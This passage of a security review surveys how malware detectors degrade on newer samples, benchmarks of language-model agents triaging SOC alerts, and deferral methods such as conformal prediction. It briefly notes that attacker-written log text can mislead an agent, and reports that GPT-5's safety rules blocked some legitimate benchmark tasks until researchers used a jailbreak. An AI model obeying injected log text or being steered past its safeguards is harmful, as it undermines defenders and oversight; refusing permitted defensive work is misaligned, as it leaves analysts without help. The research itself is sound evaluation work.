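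For *LAMDA* (2025), Haque, Hossain and colleagues collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained four common kinds of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014, then tested them on held-out apps from those years and on all the later apps. The classifier that did best on the held-out apps, a set of decision trees, missed 1.7% of the malware among them, 51% of the malware from 2016 and 2017, and 64% of the malware from 2018 to 2025. Results varied greatly between years, so these averages are rough.

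The false-alarm rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3% over the same period, so a team that tracked only that rate would have thought the detector was improving.

The old models could still distinguish malicious apps from harmless ones to some extent. In the 2018 to 2025 data, one of the old models, a neural network, scored a randomly chosen malicious app higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 84% of the time. But it missed 64% of the malware because many malicious apps now scored below the alert threshold.

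*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 detectors for Windows programs on the same files from 2017 and earlier, then tested them on files dated 2019 to 2022. The best one used decision trees and features chosen by experts, such as which system functions a program calls. MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, matched it on a random split but did much worse on later files. The later files came from a different collection, so age may not explain the entire drop.

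*AsmRAG* (2026) reports smaller losses over a shorter time. Its system looks up known programs with similar machine instructions and has a language model compare them with the new file. The developers tested it on files from June 2023 to December 2024 against older detectors, including one that uses the EMBER set of expert-chosen features.

| Detector | Training or reference data | F1 on early or similar files | F1 on later files | Source |
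|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, Android | 2013–2014 | 0.97 | 0.59 (2016–2017), 0.47 (2018–2025) | Haque and colleagues |
| Decision trees, Windows | 2017 and earlier | 0.99 | 0.78 (2019–2022) | Ponte and colleagues |
| MalConv, Windows | 2017 and earlier | 0.99 | 0.52 (2019–2022) | Ponte and colleagues |
| EMBER, Windows | Before June 2023 | 0.948 (mid-2023) | 0.905 (late 2024) | *AsmRAG* |
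| AsmRAG, Windows | Before June 2023 | 0.968 (mid-2023) | 0.951 (late 2024) | *AsmRAG* |

The table doesn't show steady progress from top to bottom. The *AsmRAG* test covers only eighteen months, and even its earliest files are newer than the reference data, so its figures don't include any immediate drop in performance. EMBER, an older method, also held up fairly well over those months.

Systems built on language models have the most stable accuracy over time. *Moirae* (2026) describes one that runs an Android app, observes what it does and decides whether it is malicious, without any training on labelled malware. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while that of CL-Malware, an older detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92% to 62%. But the new system caught only about 77% of the 2021 malware, partly because some malicious apps behave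 normally until a particular condition is met.

These results may be too favourable. A recent language model has probably been trained on public analyses of malware from 2017 to 2021, so the test apps probably weren't new to it in the way that *TESSERACT* requires. The systems' developers also ran the comparisons themselves. *MARD* (2026), which presents a similar system and also claims stable results, gives CL-Malware an accuracy of 71% in 2021, nearly ten points more than *Moirae* does. The set-up clearly affects how poorly the older detectors score.

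Retraining only partly solves the problem. *MARD* credits updates with keeping CL-Malware's F1 near 90% until 2019, before the drop. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier Android study, also found that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining.

The gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar attacks has not clearly narrowed for detectors that nobody updates. Well-chosen features and language models seem to reduce this gap for malicious files. Independent tests on attacks that appeared after a model's training would give much better evidence.

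Even less evidence is available on tools that screen SOC alerts. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing alert filters on data more recent than their training data.

### Three sources of novelty

The measurements above mostly combine several kinds of change. A case can be unfamiliar because attackers have developed a new method, the defended organisation has changed, or someone has deliberately worked around the detector. A SOC needs to respond differently to each.

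New attack methods appear all the time, though many partly resemble known ones. Haque and colleagues sorted the malware in their collection into 1,380 families, but more than 150,000 malicious apps, roughly two in five, didn't fit any of them. Known families change too. In *AndroTruth* (2025), classifiers that identify an app's malware family did substantially worse on later apps, even though the training data included every family in the test.

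The same happens with the internet addresses that some malware generates automatically to contact its operators. *DRIFT* (2026) tested three detectors of such addresses on data up to 2025 and found that misses rose sharply as the training data got older. New examples can fix this kind of error, but someone must first discover the attack and label it correctly.

When an organisation changes, its harmless activity can become unfamiliar to the detector. If a London company opens an office in Singapore, the first staff there will sign in during the middle of the night in London, and an anomaly detector may raise an alarm for each of them. The experiments on malicious files provide little evidence about this problem, because a malicious file is usually malicious in any company, while a login that is ordinary in one company may be a warning sign in another. A detector can also fail when a vendor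 moves it between customers, and Ndichu and colleagues list performance across different environments among the field's persistent gaps.

A SOC can respond by retraining the detector on recent activity. Staff usually know about a new office in advance, so they can prepare for it. But if an undetected thief is already inside the network, the retrained detector will treat the thief's activity as ordinary.

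An opponent who adapts to the detector poses a different problem, because they look for its errors instead of running into them by accident. Suppose a detector misses 1% of attacks. That is a useful estimate if attackers know nothing about the detector, but an opponent who can try 100 independent variations has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The detector's record against past attacks doesn't measure how easily someone could find its weak points.

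Ponte and colleagues tested this separately from age, using malicious files from the same period as the training data. They altered the files without breaking them, guided only by the detectors' outputs. They scored each detector from 0 to 1 on how well it kept catching the files as the changes grew. The decision trees with expert-chosen features scored 0.80 and MalConv scored 0.18. A network that treated each program as a picture scored 0.01, although its F1 on unaltered files was 0.97.

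A good result on ordinary test files is weak evidence of how well a detector will perform against a determined attacker. Retraining the detector on files the attacker has altered can fix one weakness, but the attacker can then look for another. A security operations center (SOC) also has to be careful about who can see the detector's results, since each result helps an attacker choose what to try next.

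### When learned models beat fixed signatures

Older methods are no better at handling new attacks. A fixed signature matches something specific to a known attack, such as a file's digital fingerprint or a distinctive piece of code. The fingerprint stops matching if the attacker changes a single byte of the file. More general signatures can cover many variants, but someone still has to find an example of the attack before writing the signature.

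A trained model combines hundreds or thousands of features, so a new variant can differ in many of them and still be classified as malicious. Pendlebury and colleagues note that a classifier whose training data includes even one member of a malware family may identify many others. In the test by Haque and colleagues, the detector caught over 98% of the malicious apps from 2013 and 2014 that had been held out of its training data. A list of the training apps' fingerprints would have caught only exact copies.

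*AsmRAG* explains its small losses over time in a similar way. A new variant may look different but still share instructions with older malware, because it has to do the same job. This fits Sommer and Paxson's view that machine learning is strongest at recognising similarity. A "new attack" can therefore be anything from a known program with small changes to a method that nobody has used before.

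It is harder to say how much learned models add to a good set of signatures. Both Android studies labelled apps using VirusTotal, a service that checks a file with dozens of antivirus products. An app counted as malicious if at least four products flagged it and as harmless if none did. If a classifier correctly flagged an app that every product had missed, the researchers would have counted it as a false alarm, so these tests can't show a model catching attacks that all the antivirus products miss.

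A fairer comparison would run the model and the signatures on each file the day it first appeared, then label the file later. Antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, according to earlier research cited by Pendlebury and colleagues. After that wait, researchers could count the variants the model caught before the signatures did and the harmless files it flagged.

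## How language-model agents fail when they investigate alerts

A trained detector only scores an event, while a language-model agent can search for more evidence, so it doesn't have to judge an unfamiliar alert by its text alone. But searching helps only if the agent looks in the right place and reads the results correctly. In an October 2026 test of five common methods, agents using each method closed at least 40% of the alerts that came from real attacks, even though the attacks were ordinary.

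### From an alert to a verdict

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes a simple agent whose steps are easy to follow. The agent starts with an invented web-server alert that reads only "Suspicious behaviour". A fixed query then summarises the network logs from the half-hour around the alert, listing the most common warnings and the busiest network addresses.

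The language model reads this summary and can then choose up to four ready-made queries, such as one that lists the addresses causing the most warnings, and write one of its own. It also chooses keywords to look for in the server's plain-text logs. An ordinary program checks and runs the queries.

A second call to the model summarizes the results, and a third either gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or starts another round of searches. The third call receives only this summary, so a fact the second call leaves out can't affect the verdict. In one run, the searches found 286 failed logins for a single user from a single address, and the model concluded that someone was guessing passwords.

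The researchers ran each of four small or older models 100 times on logs from an attack and 100 times on logs from a quiet period. Without the searches, no model ever called the attack malicious. Three mostly answered "uncertain", and the fourth, Gemma 3, always answered "benign". With the searches, each model recognised the attack in 81 to 100 of its 100 runs on the attack logs.

The models also called the quiet period malicious in only 2 of 400 runs. But GPT-5-mini, the one model that caught the attack every time, answered "uncertain" in all 100 of its runs on the quiet period, so an analyst would still have had to decide every harmless case. Because the test used only one attack, the hundred repetitions show how consistent the models are on that attack but can't show how they would handle others.

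Attackers can write some of the text that an agent reads, such as a web address in a log, and may use it to try to mislead the agent.

### ALERT-BENCH

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, ALERT-BENCH. They replayed four days of logs from a public dataset through a working SIEM, which produced alerts from both attacks and routine activity. They sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to an attack. The attacker mostly guessed the names of folders on a website and scanned its WordPress software for weaknesses.

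The agent starts with only one alert. It can search for related alerts by rule, machine and time, look up a user name or network address, count alerts, and look for sudden spikes. It then closes or escalates the alert. It cannot see the correct answers until it has decided.

The researchers tested five common ways of organising an agent's work. All five used the same search tools and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Some of the counts below were calculated from the published rates and scores.

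| Method | How the agent works | Attack alerts missed, of 225 | False alarms, of 1,022 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 | 0.744 |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after reading the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 | 0.625 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) | 3 | 0.622 |
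| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own decision and revises it | 115 (51.1%) | 65 | 0.550 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes and answers questions to check its decision, then revises it | 158 (70.2%) | 69 | 0.371 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, performed best and processed the fewest tokens (fragments of text), about 5,000 per alert. Chain-of-Verification processed about 33,000 per alert and missed far more attacks.

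The methods often missed different alerts. All five missed the same 26 attack alerts, but each of the other 199 was caught by at least one method. A SOC that escalated an alert whenever any of the five methods did would have caught 88% of the attack alerts, although it would also have escalated 143 (14%) of the harmless ones. So in most cases the agents had access to enough evidence to escalate, and the outcome depended on how they searched for it and interpreted it. Tsegai and colleagues examined the records of all 6,235 investigations and found three recurring faults.

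### Empty searches as proof of innocence

Suppose an agent investigates the 3 a.m. login by searching for other alerts involving the same network address and finds none. That result would be normal for an employee on a business trip, but also for a thief using the address for the first time.

How much an empty search shows depends on how often the search would find something during a real attack. Suppose it finds something in 30% of attacks and 5% of harmless logins. It then finds nothing in 70% of attacks and 95% of harmless logins, so an empty result lowers the odds of an attack by only about a quarter. If the probability of an attack was 50% before the search, it is still about 42% afterwards.

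The agents gave empty results far more weight than this. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, and 30.3% when at least one search found something. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. Across the five methods, 211 of the 602 missed attack alerts came from investigations that had found no records.

Further searching often made agents more likely to miss an attack. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. The empty results may not have caused all the misses, because an attack that leaves few traces is harder both to search for and to recognise.

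This habit is hard to notice in daily work because most alerts are harmless. Investigations that found no records led to 937 correct closures along with the 211 misses.

### Self-review that broke correct answers

Asking a model to check its own work did more harm than good in this test. With Self-Refine, the model changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 mistakes and turning 79 correct decisions into errors. With Chain-of-Verification, it corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 132 new ones.

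In its review, Self-Refine mostly changed closures into escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification mostly changed escalations into closures, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. Before the reviews, both methods had F1 scores of about 0.67, second only to Direct-Prompt.

In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent had retrieved no new records. It reinterpreted the same evidence, with its own earlier reasoning available. An analyst who reopens a case usually phones someone or checks another log, which can correct mistakes that rereading the same notes often can't.

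This result covers only two methods and one model, so it doesn't show that all machine review is useless. A reviewer that works separately from the investigator may do better, but that alone wouldn't show that it could replace a person.

### No stronger investigation before closure

An agent should investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating one, because a closed alert may never be looked at again.

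None of the five methods consistently searched more before closing an alert than before escalating it. On average, they ran between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many searches before a closure as before an escalation. For four of the methods, fewer searches returned records before a closure. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 such searches before a closure and 1.24 before an escalation.

This fault overlaps with the first, because an agent that tends to close alerts after empty searches will have fewer successful searches behind its closures. Still, a practical remedy may be to require more evidence for closing an alert than for passing it on.

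### How AIDA works

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to correct these faults. It divides the work among four parts:

- The Strategist is a language model that plans the searches and proposes a verdict, citing its evidence.
- The Executor is an ordinary program that runs the searches. It records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed.
- The Adversary is a language model that looks for errors and gaps in the proposed verdict. It sees the evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning.
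- The Judge is a language model that weighs both sides, then decides or asks for more evidence.

The Strategist can make up to five searches per round, for up to three rounds. All the parts share a record that they can add to but not delete from. The Judge can escalate an alert only if there is concrete evidence of an attack. It can close one only if there is a positive reason to think the activity is harmless, or if the investigation was thorough enough to justify closing it.

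In one case, the Strategist proposed that seven successful logins to a mail account within three minutes were an attack, with a stated confidence of 0.95. The Adversary pointed out that all seven came from the same internal address, that no login had failed, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

AIDA, also using GPT-4.1, missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) in the same set of 1,247 alerts. The best of the five methods missed 40.4%. AIDA escalated 18.4% of all alerts, and it cost about 11 cents and took about 13 seconds per alert.

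The improvement is large, but the debate between the parts doesn't explain the lower miss rate. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had proposed to escalate. This implies that false alarms fell from 43 to 12. The Judge never reversed a proposal to close an attack alert, and it never triggered a second round in this test.

The Strategist's instructions are a more likely explanation. They describe closing an alert as the higher-stakes decision and advise trying other search terms and time periods when a search finds little. They also say that the alert may be the only evidence of a network scan. The Strategist did investigate more thoroughly before closing alerts, making about 4.8 searches compared with 2.3 before escalating them.

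In a smaller test on 300 of the alerts, the Strategist working alone caught the same share of attacks as the whole system and used less than a fifth as many tokens. Its F1 was 0.917, compared with 0.952 for the whole system, a gap too small to rule out chance. A SOC might therefore get much of the benefit by giving a single agent better instructions, though the researchers didn't try giving the same instructions to the five original methods.

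Results also depend heavily on the choice of model. AIDA matched its GPT-4.1 score on the 300 alerts when it used Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, but its F1 was 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size.

### AIDA's precision when attacks are rare

AIDA's precision in the test was 94.8%, but 18% of the alerts were attacks. The share is usually far smaller in a working SOC, and precision falls as attacks become rarer.

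The published figures imply that AIDA escalated 230 alerts, of which 218 were real and 12 were false alarms. There were 1,022 harmless alerts in total, so the false-alarm rate was about 1.2%. If only 1 alert in 1,000 were real, then among 100,000 alerts AIDA would catch about 97 of the 100 real ones and escalate about 1,170 harmless ones. Its precision would be about 7.6%, so an analyst would investigate roughly 13 escalations for each real attack. At 1 in 10,000, the rate in the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, precision would be below 1%.

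These estimates are calculated rather than measured. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it is based on only twelve false alarms. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 2%, which gives a precision between roughly 5% and 13% at 1 attack in 1,000. The estimates also assume that other harmless alerts would be as easy to recognise as those in the sample, 96% of which came from three detection rules.

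AIDA could still be useful despite low precision. In the 1-in-1,000 example, it would escalate only about 1.3% of alerts, so analysts would have far fewer to read. But relying on it this way is safe only if the miss rate stays near 3%, and the test gives limited evidence that it would.

### A narrow set of attacks

The comparison between AIDA and the five other methods uses one recorded scenario. In that scenario, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules that flag failed requests to a web server, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA did.

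The script shows how little the attacks varied, though nobody could have chosen its rules without knowing the answers, and it would be useless elsewhere. The scanning advice in the Strategist's instructions suits these attacks well, and the researchers had calibrated the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario.

AIDA did much worse on the five attack alerts of other kinds. It missed all three that came from scanning for network services and one of the two in which the attacker gained higher privileges. These five alerts made up only 2% of the attack alerts but accounted for four of AIDA's seven misses, though five alerts are too few to give a reliable miss rate.

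The researchers also ran AIDA, but not the other methods, on a second scenario from the same collection. This attack included password cracking, data theft and a hidden program that let the attacker control the server. About 6% of the 337 alerts were attack-related, and AIDA caught 95% of them, with a precision of 90.5%. That works out to one missed attack alert out of 20 and two false alarms.

That miss also came from searching in the wrong place. The attacker had tried many web addresses on the server in quick succession, each only once. The Strategist searched only for the address in the alert, so it found nothing but that alert. The Adversary and the Judge reviewed the same incomplete evidence and agreed to close the alert.

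### Other tests of defensive agents

Other tests have used newer models and different tasks. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) built SIABench, which includes 135 network alerts to triage. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) used 794 cases to test an agent built at Amazon Web Services. They set up cloud systems and replayed patterns from past incidents in them.

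| Test | Model | Attacks missed | Harmless cases escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT-BENCH, Direct-Prompt | GPT-4.1 | 91 of 225 (40%) | 1 of 1,022 (0.1%) |
| ALERT-BENCH, AIDA | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 225 (3%) | 12 of 1,022 (1.2%) |
| SIABench alerts | GPT-5 | 3 of 55 (5%) | 0 of 80 |
| SIABench alerts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 of 55 (2%) | 7 of 80 (9%) |
| SIR-Bench | Not named | 14 of 475 (3%) | 85 of 319 (27%) |

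The SIABench results look much better than those of the five methods in ALERT-BENCH, but the SIABench task was easier in one important way, because each alert came with a file of the relevant network traffic and the agent didn't have to work out where the evidence was. The models were also newer, and no one has run GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ALERT-BENCH to separate the effect of the newer models from that of the easier task.

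The Amazon agent's false-alarm rate was high partly because the harmless cases in the test imitated attacks. Begimher and colleagues say that experienced analysts typically catch 85 to 90% of attacks and correctly dismiss 70 to 80% of harmless alerts. The agent caught 97% and correctly dismissed 73%. But the figures for analysts come from SOC operations, not from the same 794 cases, so they don't show that the agent would beat an analyst. Amazon staff built both the agent and the test. Their breakdown by type of attack implies about 100 false alarms, not 85.

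Longer investigations are harder. SIABench also contains 25 incidents with 229 questions, such as which file the attacker downloaded. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the eleven models, averaged 82% correct answers per incident, but it answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25. Agents often failed because one mistake kept them from answering later questions. For example, an agent that couldn't extract a malicious document from the network traffic couldn't answer any later question about it.

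Jajodia and colleagues found that older models often gave up or got stuck repeating the same command, but newer ones rarely did. However, GPT-5's safety rules blocked some of the tasks. To get it to complete them all, the researchers had to use a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round such rules), which a SOC could hardly rely on during an incident.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 57 tables of logs from a fictional company's cloud systems. Each question starts from one alert and asks about something several steps later in the attack. A correct answer scores 1, and an answer that includes an intermediate finding earns partial credit. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.338, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average, 0.606. The five methods in ALERT-BENCH might therefore do better with a newer model, although a model that searches better may still misread an empty result.

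CyberSOCEval, a 2025 benchmark, covers malware analysis and reasoning about threat reports. Jajodia and colleagues describe it as using multiple-choice questions and single-step tasks, so it provides little evidence of whether an agent can carry out an investigation.

All these tests use replayed, simulated or training material. *CORTEX* (2025), which describes a system that also splits triage among several agents, comes closer to daily practice because it includes records of analysts' workflows from production environments. But these records don't show how an agent would perform in a working SOC, where attacks are rarer and nobody has labelled the answers in advance.

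### Common attacks and new ones

The attacks in ALERT-BENCH are among the most common on the internet, and existing detection rules had already flagged every one of them. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well agents handle new methods of attack or attacks that raise no alert. It does show that an agent can fail on familiar attacks. GPT-4.1 missed at least 40% of these attack alerts with each of the five methods, even though public writing about security often covers website scans.

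The other tests add little evidence on how agents handle new attack methods. The attacks in ExCyTIn-Bench copy known ones from recent years, and SIR-Bench replays variations on past incidents. Jajodia and colleagues gave GPT-5 four training exercises published after its training data ended, and it answered 17 of 20 questions correctly. This makes it less likely that the model had memorised the answers in the main test. But new exercises can use old techniques, just as DARPA's competition planted new flaws of familiar types.

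A new method of attack would probably make empty searches more common, because an agent that doesn't know how the attack works may not know which traces to look for. An agent that treats an empty result as reassuring would then be most likely to close the cases that most need a person to review them. This is an inference from the faults in ALERT-BENCH, where nobody has measured it. A direct test would compare the share of alerts the agent closes for familiar attacks with the share it closes for attacks whose methods became public only after the model's training.

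An agent can't always tell whether unfamiliar activity is harmless by searching further, because the logs may not show, for example, that an employee is on a business trip. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that some events remain ambiguous until the agent learns whether the organisation expected them, and they suggest giving it access to information such as staff roles and approved maintenance work. If this information isn't recorded, the agent has to ask someone who knows.

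## How a tool decides which cases to pass to a person

When the logs don't contain enough information to decide an alert, a tool should leave the decision to someone who can find out more, such as the analyst who phoned the employee about the 3 a.m. login. This is called deferral. Engineers have to write a rule for when a tool defers, and most such rules use the tool's own confidence, which works for borderline versions of familiar cases but often fails on unfamiliar ones. A SOC therefore also needs triggers that don't depend on confidence, and regular checks on the alerts the tool closed.

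### Weighing a review against a miss

Suppose an alert has probability p of being a real attack, a review costs c, and reviewing a real attack prevents a loss of L. Closing the alert unread has an expected cost of pL. Reviewing it costs c whether or not the attack is real. Review is cheaper when c is less than pL, which gives the rule:

escalate if p > c / L

If a review costs $30 and a missed attack costs $300,000, a review is worth paying for when the chance that the alert is a real attack exceeds 1 in 10,000. An alert that is 99.9% likely to be harmless still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attack, which is ten times that threshold.

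L includes only the loss that a review would prevent. If analysts recognise 90% of the attacks they review, and acting on a recognised attack prevents half the damage, L falls to $135,000 and the threshold rises to 1 in 4,500. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) also treats triage as a problem in which a missed attack and an unnecessary investigation do different amounts of harm.

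If a review costs $30 and a missed attack costs $300,000, reviewing an average alert would just break even in the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, where about 1 in 10,000 alerts was real. The tool would have to identify which alerts are riskier than average, but the probabilities involved are far too small for most models to estimate reliably.

### Calibration at very low probabilities

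A calibrated model's scores match the actual frequency of attacks. Engineers check this by grouping alerts with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share of its alerts that were attacks. If the two differ, the engineers can fit a correction using labelled alerts left out of the model's training data.

A small error in the estimated probability of an attack can reverse the decision when the estimate is near the threshold. Suppose a model gives each of 100,000 alerts a 1 in 20,000 chance of being an attack, but the true figure is 1 in 5,000. At the model's estimate, there would be 5 attacks and a loss of $1.5 million, which is less than the $3 million cost of reviewing every alert, so the rule closes them all. At the true rate, there are 20 attacks and the loss is $6 million. The two probabilities would look the same on an ordinary calibration chart, which runs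 from 0 to 1.

Checking such a low probability also takes a lot of data. If the true rate were 1 attack in 10,000 alerts, a sample of 30,000 alerts would still contain no attacks about 5% of the time, so reviewing that many without finding one would only just support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

A calibrated model isn't necessarily useful either. In the large SOC, a model that scored every alert at 1 in 10,000 would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish one alert from another. The cost rule therefore works better for groups of alerts than for single scores. If analysts have found 5 attacks among 2,000 alerts of one type, that type is clearly worth reviewing.

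### Trading coverage for fewer errors

A tool that can't estimate exact probabilities may still rank cases from most to least certain. Engineers can then let it decide the more certain cases and leave the rest to people. A risk-coverage curve shows the result: coverage is the share of cases the tool decides, and risk is its error rate on those cases. Here is an invented example with 10,000 files:

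| Coverage | Files the tool decides | Errors among them | Risk | Files left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 0 |
| 90% | 9,000 | 180 | 2% | 1,000 |
| 70% | 7,000 | 35 | 0.5% | 3,000 |

The first 1,000 deferrals remove 320 errors, but the next 2,000 remove only 145. A team can use the curve to decide how many deferrals are worth the work. But the curve is based on past cases and may not hold for different ones. It also falls only if the tool assigns lower confidence to its wrong decisions, and the 20 MB payroll theft would be among the decisions it gave the highest confidence.

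For a tool that closes alerts, the share of real threats it closes is a better measure of risk than the overall error rate. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, plotted this share for a system at the security company Sophos. AACT predicts whether an analyst would place an alert in an investigation, and closes the alert if the probability is low enough. In one test it could remove 34% of alerts while closing 1.5% of those that deserved investigation.

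Results also depend on how researchers count the deferred cases. Turcotte and colleagues compared AACT with DeepCASE, an older system that leaves an alert unscored if it isn't close enough to a known group. DeepCASE left an average of 8,558 of about 127,000 test alerts unscored, and 6,389 of those, or three in four, were attacks. Its recall was 93% on the alerts it scored and 67% on all alerts. A SOC would benefit from those deferrals only if someone reviewed them.

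### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold does not account for how accurate the reviewers are. If a model's confidence in a verdict is 95% but analysts get that kind of case right 99% of the time, it may be worth passing the case to them. If the model's confidence is 70% and analysts are right only 60% of the time, it may be better to keep the model's answer.

In learning to defer, engineers train a tool to compare the model's likely errors with the analysts'. One model predicts the answer, and another decides whether to use it or pass the case to an analyst. Engineers train them to minimise average loss, which includes the model's errors on the cases it keeps, the analysts' errors on the cases it passes on, and the effort of review. At best, this keeps average loss low on cases that resemble the training data, with no guarantee for any single case. A new attack can make the estimates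 of both the model's and the analysts' errors wrong, because neither has a record on that kind of attack.

In *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested a learning-to-defer system that keeps learning from analysts' corrections. Four classifiers give each alert a priority, and another model learns which priorities to pass to an analyst. The researchers simulated twelve weeks of work with one analyst and about 400 alerts an hour. They compared the system with a fixed rule that passes an alert to the analyst when fewer than three of the four classifiers agree.

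On one public dataset, the classifiers alone gave the right priority to 84% of critical alerts, the fixed rule to 86% and the learned system to 98%. On the second dataset, only 63% of critical alerts reached the deferral step, because the analyst ran out of time, and the learned system gave all of those the right priority. The rest kept the classifiers' priorities, which were right about 62% of the time. This implies that about 86% of all critical alerts in the second dataset ended up with the right priority.

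The simulated analyst took every answer from the dataset's labels and never made a mistake, so a real team would do worse. The system also stores each of the analyst's decisions and reuses it for matching alerts. Jalalvand and colleagues note that a wrong decision would stay in the store and could not be corrected, so if an analyst mistakenly closed an alert about a real attack, the system could keep closing alerts about the same kind of attack.

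### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a stronger guarantee. It compares a new case with past cases of each class and produces a set of plausible labels instead of one answer.

In the payroll example, employees downloaded between 5 and 10 MB after signing in. Engineers first choose a nonconformity measure, a number for how unusual a case is within its class. Here it could be how far a download is from the harmless average of 7.5 MB. A new sign-in with a 9.5 MB download is 2 MB from that average. If 20 of 99 past harmless sign-ins were at least that far away, the new one's p-value for "harmless" is (20 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 21%, where the added ones count the new sign-in itself. The 20 MB download is farther from the average than any of the past sign-ins, so its p-value is 1%.

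The engineers also choose an error level ε, such as 5%, and the method drops any label whose p-value is no higher than that. It keeps "harmless" for the 9.5 MB download and drops it for the 20 MB one. The 20 MB download is also unlike the past thefts, which were all under 3 MB, so the method drops "attack" too if it has enough past thefts for comparison. A tool can decide cases with one label left and pass those with both or neither to a person.

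The correct label stays in the set with probability at least 1 − ε. This is because a new harmless sign-in, if it comes from the same source as the old ones, is equally likely to take any place when all 100 are ranked by how unusual they are. It therefore has a 5% chance of being among the five most unusual.

That argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. It also requires every new case to belong to a class that the engineers had examples of. A new method of attack can violate both conditions, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

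If fewer than 5% of cases are attacks, a tool that always answered "harmless" would meet a 95% guarantee while missing every attack. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating each class separately, so that the guarantee also holds for attacks alone. But to rule out "attack" at a 1% error level, the tool needs at least 99 past attacks for comparison, and few SOCs have that many of one kind.

The choice of nonconformity measure can also remove the benefit. If nonconformity meant closeness to the classifier's boundary, the 20 MB download would rank as the most typical harmless sign-in, because it lies farthest from the boundary. Its p-value would be 100%, and the tool would close the case.

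Cruz and colleagues tested a different way to recognise unfamiliar cases, a classifier whose probabilities fall towards zero far from its training data. It marks such cases "unknown" for an expert to review. On their 1999 data, it only matched a standard classifier overall, at 91.5% accuracy, because over 95% of the test samples were of known kinds. It scored higher once accuracy on the unknown kinds counted for about 7% of the score. A test with mostly familiar cases can therefore fail to show the benefit of passing unfamiliar ones to a person.

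### Transcend and its successor

Novel cases violate the assumption behind conformal prediction, and Transcend, a system from 2017, uses this to detect them. It computes a p-value, called credibility, for each verdict an ordinary classifier gives. Low credibility suggests that the new case doesn't come from the same source as the old ones, so Transcend rejects the verdict and sets the case aside for further analysis.

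The original method had to retrain the classifier once for every training example. In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) estimated that this would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Transcendent, their successor to the method, took between 11 and 46 hours. They also pointed out that the first test of the original method had combined two collections of apps, which made the newer apps easier to recognise as different.

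Barbero and colleagues tested Transcendent, a system that rejects a classifier's verdicts by comparing them with past cases. They trained the classifier on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years, with thresholds set to reject less than 15% of verdicts on the 2014 apps. Without rejection, the classifier's F1 averaged between 0.44 and 0.48 over the four years. On the verdicts that Transcendent kept, three versions of the system averaged 0.76, 0.83 and 0.95. Rejecting verdicts by the classifier's own probabilities gave only 0.39 to 0.53. This is good evidence that comparison with past cases can catch errors that those probabilities miss.

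In two of the versions, the rejected verdicts had an F1 of zero in every month, so the classifier would have missed every malicious app among them. Barbero and colleagues conclude that all the rejected verdicts were wrong, but F1 doesn't count correctly classified harmless apps, so it can't show how many of those the system rejected needlessly.

Rejections rose to an average of about 26 a day as the apps changed. That is well below the 80 files a day that earlier research estimated an average company could label, but the test contained only about 140 apps a day. At the same rate, a company receiving 10,000 files a day would have to examine nearly 1,900 of them.

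Standard conformal prediction did poorly on the same data. Barbero and colleagues tested a method that uses it both to choose the verdict and to decide what to reject, and the verdicts it kept were about as accurate as those it rejected. Transcendent's advantage was greatest when the data had changed. On a collection of PDF files that changed little over time, even the classifier's probabilities worked fairly well.

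Even so, Transcendent may miss some new attacks. For the type of classifier in the Android test, Barbero and colleagues describe measuring nonconformity by closeness to the boundary, the same measure that would accept the 20 MB download. The Android features record only whether something is present, so no app could be extreme in the way a very large download is. A SOC that used this measure on byte counts might get much worse results.

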